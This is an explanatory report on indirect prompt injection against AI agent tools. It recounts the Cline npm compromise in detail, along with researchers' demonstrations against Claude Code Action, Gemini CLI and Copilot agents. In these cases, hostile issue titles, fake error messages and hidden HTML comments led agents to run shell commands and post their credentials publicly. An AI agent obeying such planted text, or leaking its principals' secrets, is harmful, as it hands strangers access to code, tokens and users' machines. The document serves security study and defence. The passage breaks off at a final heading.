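# Prompt injection attacks across AI agent tools: the reported cases and what they show about extensible agents

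## How agents come to obey text written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often without a person approving each step. The tools may let it search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, so that the agent obeys that person instead of its user. Since 2025, attackers have used this method, or researchers have shown that it works, against many products. The best-documented cases involve coding agents such as Cline, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which write and repair software for programmers.

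### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces text, so an ordinary program around it has to open files and run commands. The program gives the model the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. When the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Repairing one failing test may take dozens of these rounds, during which the agent reads source files, error messages and documentation written by people the user has never met.

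The user's words and the output of tools reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Vendors insert tags to mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. But the model has to learn what the tags mean, and nothing outside the model enforces them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a model has no inherent notion of "data" or "instruction", since it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

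Engineers have met this flaw before, in telephone networks and databases. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that callers could whistle commands to the telephone switch because voices and control signals shared a line. In the 1980s the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query first and then treat whatever the visitor types only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. English has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions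 wherever they appear.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what several models rely on, other than tags, to identify the source of a text. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then tested the classifier on text written in the style of a user's message. In one model, style largely overrode the tag. The classifier gave a 99.7% probability that the text came from the user when it was tagged correctly, and still gave 87.6% when it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

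Those laboratory results do not mean that agents obey every order they come across. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain injected command succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one. A better-disguised version of the same command succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts. A model that rejects every hostile text its makers tested may therefore still obey a new one.

Developers can make injection harder by marking off outside text and warning the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that convert instructions and data into the same internal representation, unless something enforces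 a separation between the two. This does not rule out reducing the attack success rate or adding controls outside the model.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the direct form of the attack, in which the hostile text arrives through the user's own input. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

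### The ways to extend an agent

Vendors let third parties add capabilities to their agents. The agents, the additions and the sites that distribute the additions form an extensible agent ecosystem. Nearly every kind of addition brings in text that the model will read, but the kinds differ in who writes that text and when the model reads it.

**MCP servers.** An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025. The server's developer writes a tool description for each tool, a short text that explains to the model what the tool does. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the agent's program requests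 the server's list of tools, and the model then selects which to call. The descriptions usually enter the model's input before the user has typed anything (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, 2026). The output of each call is added later and may include text written by a third party, such as a customer's complaint.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a hostile server can attack an agent before the agent has called any of the server's tools. Consent prompts mostly come too late to prevent this. An earlier revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), required programs to get the user's explicit consent before a tool call, and classed descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. But a model has to read the descriptions to choose a tool, so it takes in the untrusted text anyway.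 A server may also change its list of tools later, so someone who checked the descriptions at installation may never have seen the ones the model reads today.

**Skills.** A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic devised the format and released it as an open standard, and anyone can write a skill. According to Agent Skills, the standard's own site, an agent loads only the skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs scripts or opens further files as needed. The instructions in a hostile skill can therefore go unread for weeks after someone installs it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats this gap between insertion and activation as a recurring pattern and warns that a single scan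 can miss an attack that a later task triggers.

**Plugins and editor extensions.** A plugin bundles several additions, such as skills and the settings for an MCP server, so that the user can install them in one step. It may also contain hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work, whether or not the model has read anything. An editor extension is a program that runs inside a code editor such as Visual Studio Code. Some agents, such as Cline, are editor extensions. The publisher writes both the extension's code and any text it passes to a model. The code starts when the editor activates the extension, usually with the user's permissions, so a hostile extension can do harm even without a model's help.

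An instruction file is a text file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads from a project's folder at the start of every session and treats as guidance. The project's maintainers write it, but anyone whose changes they accept can in effect write it too, as can any program with permission to write to the folder. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, the most widely shared format, according to its website. The site also says that the file nearest to the code takes precedence over those higher up, and that the agent will try to run the checks the file lists. Both behaviors would be useful to an attacker. The user's chat messages still override the file, but this helps only if a message happens to contradict it.

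Among these additions, instruction files are the most common in public code. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,923 projects on the code-hosting service GitHub that had set up at least one coding agent. Of those with settings for Claude Code, 94.6% had an instruction file, 9.6% had skills and 4.5% had a file that configured MCP servers. These figures cover only what programmers store with a project's code, so they miss any server or skill that someone installs privately. An attacker who plants an instruction file does not need to know which agent the victim uses, because several products can read the same file. The AGENTS.md format began as OpenAI's format for Codex, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the products that adopted it.

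A workflow agent runs automatically on a code-hosting service when someone opens an issue (a bug report or a request) or proposes a change to the code. Maintainers use it to sort reports, answer questions and review contributions. They write its standing instructions, but the text it works on comes from whoever submitted the issue or change, and on a public project that can be anyone with a free account. The agent reads the text as soon as it arrives, typically with nobody watching. A stranger can therefore choose when to attack a workflow agent, whereas an attack on a programmer's own agent has to wait until the programmer opens a file containing the attack.

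### The confused deputy

Obeying a stranger is dangerous when the agent has permissions the stranger lacks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

Suppose Ines maintains a free calendar program and sets up an agent to answer bug reports. The agent may read every file in the project, including a private one that holds the mailing list password, and it may post public replies. Tom, who has no access to the private file, reports that the calendar shows the wrong month and asks for the reply to include the file's contents, supposedly to help find the bug. The agent reads the file and posts it. Its mistake is using Ines's permissions for Tom's purpose. No access control has failed, because the agent was allowed both to read the file and to post replies.

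In conventional software, a developer can fix a confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it acts. That check needs a reliable record of who asked for what, and the model has none once Ines's instructions and Tom's report have become one stream of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. Following this advice, Ines should ask what Tom could do with the agent's permissions, however sensible the agent's instructions look.

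### Registries, publishing tokens and build workflows

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from a package registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. To release a new version of a package, a maintainer usually has to give the registry a secret called a publishing token. Anyone who steals the token can publish new versions under the project's name. A new version can reach thousands of machines within hours because many projects fetch updates automatically, and some packages run code when they are installed.

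Many projects release packages through an automated build workflow, which a code-hosting service runs to test the code, assemble the package and send it to the registry. The workflow needs access to the publishing token. If a workflow agent runs in the same project and isn't isolated from the release steps, a stranger could use a bug report to manipulate the agent and tamper with the package that users install. The coding agent Cline's users were exposed to this kind of harm in February 2026, when someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of its package.

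### Sorting the cases

The press uses one name for the cases since 2025, but the hostile text does different things for the attacker. In injection as entry, the attacker starts with no access and gains it by writing an issue or a web page that an agent obeys. In prompt as payload, the attacker's code is already running on the victim's machine, perhaps through a poisoned package, and uses prompts to make the victim's own agents do things such as look for passwords. Greshake and colleagues foresaw something close to the second kind in 2023, when they wrote that prompts themselves could act as malware.

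A model that never confused data with instructions would prevent injection as entry. It would do much less against prompt as payload, because code running with the user's permissions can start the agent and enter a request just as the user would. That code can also read many of the same files without the agent. Using the agent saves the attacker effort and may make the theft look like ordinary work. Some incidents contain both, and each step needs its own label: an injected instruction exposes a token, the thief publishes a poisoned package, and the package then sends prompts to the agents of whoever installs it.

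Cases also differ in how much they prove. An incident is harm in the wild if an attacker, acting without permission, caused a real victim to lose data, money, or control of a machine or package. It is a failed attempt in the wild if a safeguard, an alert maintainer or the model's refusal stopped a real attacker. It is a demonstration if researchers carried out the attack on their own accounts, in a test copy of the product, or with the owner's agreement. A demonstration on a product as the vendor ships it proves that the vulnerability existed, but not that anyone exploited it. Often it doesn't show how reliably the attack works either, because a model may obey a text on one run and ignore it on the next, and researchers tend to publish the runs that succeeded.

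Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. They are often the first to see an incident, but they also have a reason to make it sound large, so a number from one such company alone deserves more caution than one that the victim or an independent researcher has confirmed. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 284 distinct attacks in their sources, which include real incidents, sandbox tests and theoretical proposals. They caution that such counts reflect what people have written about, which may have little to do with how often anyone attacks an agent in practice.

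## The compromise of the Cline package, February 2026

Cline is an open-source agent that programmers run inside an editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized person released a new version of the command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline from npm also got OpenClaw, a separate agent. This was harm in the wild, since Cline lost control of its package and its users got software they had not chosen. The attacker very probably got in through a bug report containing instructions that Cline's own workflow agent followed. The evidence for that first step is good but circumstantial, though several widely read accounts treat it as settled.

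### An agent that anyone could trigger

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a workflow agent to their GitHub project to give new issues a first response. It ran Anthropic's model Claude through the Claude Code Action, a ready-made component that Anthropic supplies for such workflows. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to this component by September 2026, though the count doesn't show how many of them respond to strangers.

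The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in Cline's set-up within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). The maintainers had used a wildcard that made the agent respond to any GitHub user, including people without write access to the project. They had also given Claude tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, though sorting bug reports takes little more than reading them. The workflow then pasted the title of each new issue into Claude's prompt, beside the maintainers' instructions. The tags that vendors use to mark tool output did not help, because the title arrived inside the message that Claude was trained to obey.

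Khan tried titles that looked like technical notices, with instructions for the agent to install a helper package before continuing the triage. Programmers often install helper packages, so the request did not look out of place. The package's address also looked like Cline's own because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, GitHub makes the contents of a fork (someone else's copy of a project) reachable through the original project's address. The package contained a script that npm runs automatically during installation. Claude saw the install command but not the script, so it could not judge what the code would do.

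Khan ran these tests as a demonstration on a copy of the project, using his own Anthropic account and a workflow that differed from Cline's only in its logging. He wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time. In a statement excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he later stressed that he had done no overt testing on Cline's own repository. A newer model might have refused, since Isbarov and colleagues report that the leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in issues and proposed changes. But Cline relied only on the model's judgement to stop a title written by a stranger from leading to commands being run in a shell.

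### Poisoning the build cache

Code running in the triage workflow could not publish a release by itself. Cline had limited the workflow's GitHub permissions to reading the code and writing on issues, and the only secret the code could access directly was the Claude API key. Willison (2026) pointed out that these restrictions should have limited the damage from a prompt injection, but they failed to do so because the triage workflow shared a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases.

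A build cache stores files between workflow runs so that they don't have to be downloaded again. Each entry is labeled with a key. When a workflow needs the packages that Cline depends on, it looks up the key and, if it finds an entry, uses whatever is inside. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read from and write to the same cache, even if it was never set up to use one.

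GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that the triage workflow lacked. But GitHub allowed each project 10 GB of cache by default and discarded the least recently used entries once the total exceeded that. Code in the triage workflow could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then store a poisoned entry under one of their keys. The key was easy to predict because the nightly workflow computed it from the operating system's name and a fingerprint of a file in Cline's public code. The nightly workflow would load the poisoned entry at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing tokens.

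Replacing cache entries had become much easier a month before Cline added its agent. GitHub used to clear excess entries once every 24 hours, so an attacker without permission to delete entries might have to wait a day for a key to come free. On 20 November 2025, GitHub began clearing them immediately, which let an attacker evict and replace entries within minutes, in a single workflow run. Khan had already released Cacheract, an open-source tool that demonstrates cache poisoning. From December, Cacheract automated the whole sequence, so someone attacking Cline would not have had to develop the method themselves.

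### Why the nightly tokens were enough

Cline published production versions separately from its nightly experimental builds. The production workflow did not use the cache, and Cline later told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution protected the production version, because the tokens used to publish the nightly builds could publish it too.

The nightly workflows held three tokens. Two were for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and its open alternative, OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions. Both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned Cline's nightly and production extensions. The third token was for npm, which ties a token to a package, and Cline released its nightly and production builds under one package name. Anyone holding these tokens could therefore publish a production release from their own computer, without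 the maintainer's approval that Cline's workflow required.

The extension tokens were more dangerous because a hostile version of the extension could have reached the source code and passwords on users' machines. Cline had recently reached five million installs, and editors often update extensions automatically. Khan's warning was mainly about a hostile update, which never happened.

### Thirty-nine days, then the wrong token

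Khan sent Cline a private report through GitHub on 1 January 2026 and emailed the company's security address the same day. He got no answer. On 8 January he emailed a Cline developer, after another researcher had raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat, and on 18 January he sent a direct message to the chief executive on X. On 7 February he wrote to the security address again and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report.

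Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes of publication. It also stopped its release workflows from using the cache and began issuing new credentials and cancelling the old ones. On 10 February an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token, and that it had checked its past releases and found none unauthorised. It also called its slow response to the January report unacceptable.

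Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that someone had deleted the wrong npm token during the rotation and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens and saw none listed as active, but the exposed token did not appear on that page. Trying the exposed token would have revealed the mistake in seconds, and the anonymous email had given Cline a specific reason to try it. Cline admitted the mistake to Khan on 17 February, after someone had used the token.

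### The release and its reach

The unauthorised version, numbered 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. According to Cline's advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV (2026) reproduces, it differed from the previous version in only one file. That file had a new version number and an added installation step, which fetched the latest OpenClaw from npm and installed it for use anywhere on the machine. The security company SafeDep compared the two packages and found the same single change (*AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, 2026). The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

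StepSecurity, which sells software release monitoring, says in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) that it flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's automated workflow had published earlier versions with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary npm account and had no such record. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later.

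Likhith also reported that the bad version had been downloaded about 4,000 times, and most later claims about the scale of the attack are based on this figure. It counts fetches of the package file, so it can overstate or understate the number of compromised programmers. Someone who installs Cline on a laptop and a desktop produces two downloads. An automated build may fetch a new copy on every run and then discard the machine. Mirrors and security scanners fetch packages without running their installation steps. However, a company's internal mirror may download a package once and pass it to many employees.

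The figure is also close to Cline's ordinary traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. The security company Socket estimated 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database. So the attacker did not draw in unusual numbers of people. The usual mixture of people and machines fetched Cline that morning, and nobody has published how many were people.

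The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This confirms that the added step ran on real machines, though Microsoft gave no number. Other writers were less careful. The security firm grith.ai wrote of 4,000 compromised developer machines in a headline that LWN repeated in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) described thousands of systems with a rogue OpenClaw that had full system access.

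Even where the installation succeeded, OpenClaw was probably not running. It normally works through a background service called the Gateway, and Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, noted that the added step neither installed nor started the Gateway. LWN readers added that OpenClaw can do nothing until someone connects it to a language model, which the attacker had not done. Likhith called it a persistent backdoor that survives restarts, but that describes OpenClaw after its owner has set it up. Plate's and Likhith's companies both sell protection against such attacks, but the added step was a single install command, which supports Plate's account. The post *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* was therefore probably wrong to assume that OpenClaw was still running unnoticed on many of these machines.

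### How the attacker got the token

Khan kept checking Cline's build records after his report because the method was public. Aikido Security had already described the same misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd, and Cacheract was free to download. Between 31 January and 3 February he saw several nightly release runs in which the final clean-up step failed without producing any output. Cacheract hides its code in that step, and Khan knew that a faulty copy would cause this kind of failure, which is otherwise extremely rare. He concluded that someone had poisoned Cline's cache. He called the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

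Michael Bargury, another security researcher, found the missing evidence on 18 February, the day after the release. He searched a public archive of GitHub activity using Raptor, a set-up that uses Claude Code for security investigations. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* (Bargury, 2026) reported a deleted issue, number 8904, whose title contained an instruction for the triage agent to install a package from a stranger's fork. The wording closely followed that of Khan's tests. An account named "glthub-actions", which imitates the name of GitHub's own automation by replacing the "i" with a lowercase L, had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Within about five minutes, the account had closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed several more test issues over the next three days.

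That was twelve days before Khan published. The fuller report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), suggests that the attacker had been watching Khan's public activity on GitHub. Khan confirmed that his test copy of the project was public, so anyone could have read the hostile titles he tried there from 2 January. There is no message or log of the attacker reading them, but the similar wording is hard to explain otherwise.

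Khan's post on 9 February probably did not give the attacker the method, although Snyk's account roughly suggests that it did. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within half an hour of the post, and the nightly build it led to ran only once a day, so a reader who started from the post would have had almost no time to steal a token. Whoever used the token on 17 February had most likely held it since before the 9th. If Bargury is right, the leak came from Khan's public test copy while Cline was leaving his messages unanswered.

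The published evidence does not fully connect issue 8904 to the stolen token. The attacker's package downloaded a further script from a page that no longer exists, and Bargury could not recover the script. Nobody has published a log that shows the token leaving Cline's systems, or evidence of who used it on 17 February. Bargury attributes the whole chain to glthub-actions with high confidence and dates the compromise of the credentials to the minute when the issue opened. That time cannot be exact, because the nightly build ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, nearly two hours before the issue appeared. A poisoned cache could not have reached the tokens until the following night at the earliest. The failures Khan noticed are also better evidence of tampering than of theft, because they suggest that the copy of Cacheract was not working properly.

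Cline has not offered another explanation. In answering how the incident happened, its post-mortem describes the same chain, but only as something an attacker "could" do, and then turns to the failed rotation. SafeDep wrote that the exact method of theft had not been publicly confirmed. The remaining evidence is a hostile issue aimed at the right workflow, signs of cache poisoning three days later in the workflow that held the tokens, and then the use of one of those tokens. This sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is reasonable to treat the case as injection as entry, though that is an inference. The poisoned package itself was not a case of prompt as payload, because it installed an agent but gave it no instructions.

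### Why OpenClaw?

Someone who can add an installation step to a popular package can run almost any program on the machines that install it, including one that steals passwords. The attacker who compromised the Cline package installed a well-known open-source tool but did not start it.

Some security companies saw the choice of OpenClaw as sinister. Snyk quoted the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who argued that an attacker who can prompt an agent remotely needs no custom malware, since "the agent is the implant". This is a real concern about agents in general, but it depends on the attacker being able to reach the agent, and nothing in version 2.3.0 provided a way to do so. Likhith pointed to a serious vulnerability in older versions of OpenClaw, but the added step installed the latest version, which already had the fix.

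Plate thought the attack was more like a prank. Several LWN readers agreed, while others wondered whether someone wanted to inflate OpenClaw's installation numbers or use the scare to sell something. Bargury leaned towards a bug hunter making a point. The day before it attacked Cline, the glthub-actions account probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for researchers to attack. There it used a different technique, which hid commands in the name of a code branch and involved no AI. The anonymous email of 10 February would fit this reading as well, since a thief planning serious harm has little reason to announce that the stolen credentials still work, but nobody has shown that the attacker sent it.

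The best argument that this was a stunt is that the attacker did not do more harm. Anyone who took all three tokens around the end of January could have pushed a hostile extension to Cline's users at any time until 9 February, but Cline's audit found no sign that anyone tried. Still, a bug hunter acting in good faith would not have published to real users, and the disguised account name and the quickly retitled issue suggest the attacker knew that Cline had not agreed to the test. Whatever the motive, the attacker's restraint spared users worse harm, since none of Cline's safeguards stopped the release before it reached them.

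### What Cline said and changed

Cline has been open about its mistakes but has played down the result. In its post-mortem, it wrote that nobody had received malicious code, that no user data had leaked and that OpenClaw posed no security risk. It rated the incident as low severity. OSV nevertheless lists version 2.3.0 as containing malicious code, based on GitHub's malware data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as malicious. Cline was judging the software that was installed, whereas the maintainers of a malware database also have to consider whether users agreed to install it.

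Bargury objected to the low rating and thought the severity was the highest possible. The rating is fair for the damage done, but it doesn't reflect the access behind it, since the attacker could have used the same token to deliver password-stealing malware just as easily. To find out whether anyone had used that access earlier, Cline checked every release since 21 December. It traced each version of its editor extensions to an authorised workflow run and compared its npm packages file by file with the source code. It found no unauthorised release other than 2.3.0. Cline carried out this audit itself, and at the time of the post-mortem it was still arranging for outside firms to examine its build systems.

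The company removed its AI triage workflows and wrote that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, with no shell access. It concluded that giving a model a shell in a workflow that reads strangers' text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Its release workflows no longer use the cache. Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials issued to its workflow. Plate noticed in the package records that Cline had already been using that method before the attack, but the company had apparently never disabled publishing with the older kind of token.

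Two of the changes have nothing to do with AI. Staff who rotate a credential must now test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page, and the company has promised to monitor its security inbox and answer reports within set times. Either change might have prevented the release of 17 February. If the company had answered Khan's report promptly, it would have closed the triage workflow almost four weeks before issue 8904 appeared. Staff would also have disabled the stolen token if they had tested it properly and found that it still worked.

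## The same weakness in several vendors' GitHub agents

The risky design of Cline's triage agent was not unusual. Between late 2025 and August 2026, researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub to follow instructions from strangers in similar workflows. Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations, and Cline is the case where this kind of design led to harm.

### Secrets, tools and a stranger's text

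In December 2025, the month Cline added its agent, the security company Aikido warned that many other projects had made the same mistake. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described workflows that pasted text from issues, proposed changes or commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes) into a model's prompt. These workflows also gave the model access to secrets and to tools that could publish them.

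Daelman demonstrated the danger on the workflow that Google used to sort issues for its own agent, Gemini CLI. Google had put each issue's title and body into environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This is a standard precaution against strangers slipping shell commands into a workflow, but it does nothing against prompt injection because the model still reads the text. Google had also limited the agent to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but the editing command was enough for the attack. Daelman wrote a test issue that began with a report of a broken login button and continued with a passage laid out like part of the project's own instruction file. In that passage, he told the agent to write its credentials into the issue, and Gemini did so.

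The exposed credentials were a key for Google's Gemini service and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. A Google Cloud token could have leaked in the same way. Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the project with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

The warning also covered Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, and GitHub's AI Inference, a simpler component that sends prompts to a model. These three were safer by default. Claude Code and Codex ran only for people with write access to the project unless a maintainer turned that check off, and Codex was exposed only if the maintainer also weakened a second safety setting. AI Inference became dangerous when a maintainer connected it to GitHub's MCP server with a powerful token. But Daelman found that once the check in Claude Code was off, an attacker could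 almost always obtain a privileged token. Leaving the attacker's text out of the prompt did not prevent this, because Claude could still fetch the text with a tool.

Aikido said that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Aikido is the only source for that number, and it sells a scanner that looks for the flaw. Daelman wrote that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions. The five may therefore include companies that no outsider could have attacked.

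### A check that any GitHub app could pass

For most users of Claude Code Action, the main protection was that only people with write access could start the agent. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed how to get around this restriction. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells security testing.

The check let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that developers register with GitHub. Anyone can register an app, and an app can open an issue in any public project, even one that hasn't installed it. Anthropic had apparently assumed that a project's administrators had installed any app acting there. Claude Code Action also checked that a human had made the request, but not in the mode that projects used for automated jobs such as triage.

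RyotaK then wrote an issue for the kind of triage workflow that Anthropic ran on its own projects. The issue's description looked like an error message, as if Claude had failed to load the issue, and included commands for trying again. Claude followed them, read the environment variables of its own process and wrote them into the public issue. The variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered Claude Code Action and passed the change on to the projects that depend on it. RyotaK's demonstration stopped at a test commit.

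Anthropic fixed the bypass on 16 January 2026, four days after the report. The next day RyotaK reported that the example triage workflow Anthropic published for others to copy contained the same wildcard that Cline used, and that many projects had inherited it. Anthropic described the setting in its documentation as a significant risk but accepted it for agents that could only write on issues. RyotaK showed that this access was enough for a larger attack. With a stolen token for editing issues, an attacker could wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help and then rewrite the maintainer's issue before Claude read it. Claude would be running in a second workflow that could change the code, and it would treat the new text as coming from someone it should trust.

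Several rounds of fixes followed between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, made the agent ignore issues edited after it had started, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code launches. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 separate ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting strangers trigger the agent.

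### Credentials in the agent's own replies

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes successful demonstration attacks on three agents. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first flaw alone and tested the other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name "Comment and Control" is a pun on "command and control", the servers through which criminals direct malware and collect what it steals. The attacker needed no such server, because the instructions arrived in a GitHub title or comment and the agent posted the stolen credentials back to GitHub.

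The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. It inserted the title of each change directly into Claude's prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools and passed on all of the workflow's environment variables. Guan put instructions to run commands in a title, and Claude ran them and published the results in its review as if they were a security finding. An attacker could then have changed the title to something harmless and deleted the comment.

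Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan sent this to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also expose more sensitive data, such as access tokens, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company paid him $100 and raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic blocked the command he had used to list the credentials and warned in its documentation that the component "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. Guan objected that other commands could read the same data, and argued for listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not.

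The high rating applies to a badly exposed project. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, and by default GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by those changes. Guan acknowledges this but points out that some projects override the default.

Google's Gemini CLI Action read issues and their comments. The researchers added a fake section heading that presented their text as trusted, and Gemini posted its own API key in a public comment. The attack exploited the confusion about sources that Ye and colleagues measured. Google paid a bounty of $1,337.

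GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. It starts work on an issue only after someone assigns the issue to it, so the attacker needed a maintainer to do that unwittingly. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but keeps in the text the agent reads. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request for debugging.

GitHub had also protected the agent with a filter for environment variables, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. The filter removed credentials from the shell in which Copilot ran commands, but not from the program that had started the shell or from an MCP server running alongside it, and commands in the shell could inspect both. The firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work. Copilot put the data, including four credentials, in a file and submitted it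 as a proposed change, which the attacker could download.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan sent the relevant part of GitHub's own filter code, and paid $500 in March 2026. In its final reply, GitHub called the exposure a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

When Lyons wrote in April, none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that lets users and scanners track a vulnerability. Guan knew of users who had locked their set-up to a vulnerable version and might never hear about the problem. The vendors did not answer Lyons's questions. Guan called the work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. That claim seems fair, because Aikido had listed four vendors' products in December but had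 published a full attack only on Gemini.

### Live attempts on public projects

In June 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a study it had begun after seeing people try such attacks on public projects. The attempts targeted workflows using several vendors' agents, and in at least one, the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, as Guan had. Microsoft did not say how many attempts it had seen.

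The best-described attempt took place on a fork of a major open-source documentation project. An agent there responded to every new issue and could search the project's files, read them and propose changes without supervision. Someone opened an issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how software is running. The text was a sequence of precise steps and barely resembled a conversation with a chatbot. The steps were to find a particular heading, read the file, add a supplied block of HTML at the end and propose the result as a change.

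The agent found the file and added the block, which contained an invisible image. If a maintainer or an automatic process had accepted the change, the image would have run a script in the browser of anyone who visited the documentation site. The script would have sent the attacker the visitor's session token, which keeps the visitor logged in and would have let the attacker impersonate them.

Microsoft's account implies that nobody accepted the change, so there is no known victim. The team believes the person was using the fork to find out which texts worked before disclosing or exploiting them. If so, this was a test by an unknown outsider, and no safeguard stopped it. The case still shows that an agent with no shell and no direct write access can help an attacker. The agent only had to prepare a plausible change, and a busy reviewer could easily miss one invisible image on a long page.

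### One tool inside the sandbox and one outside

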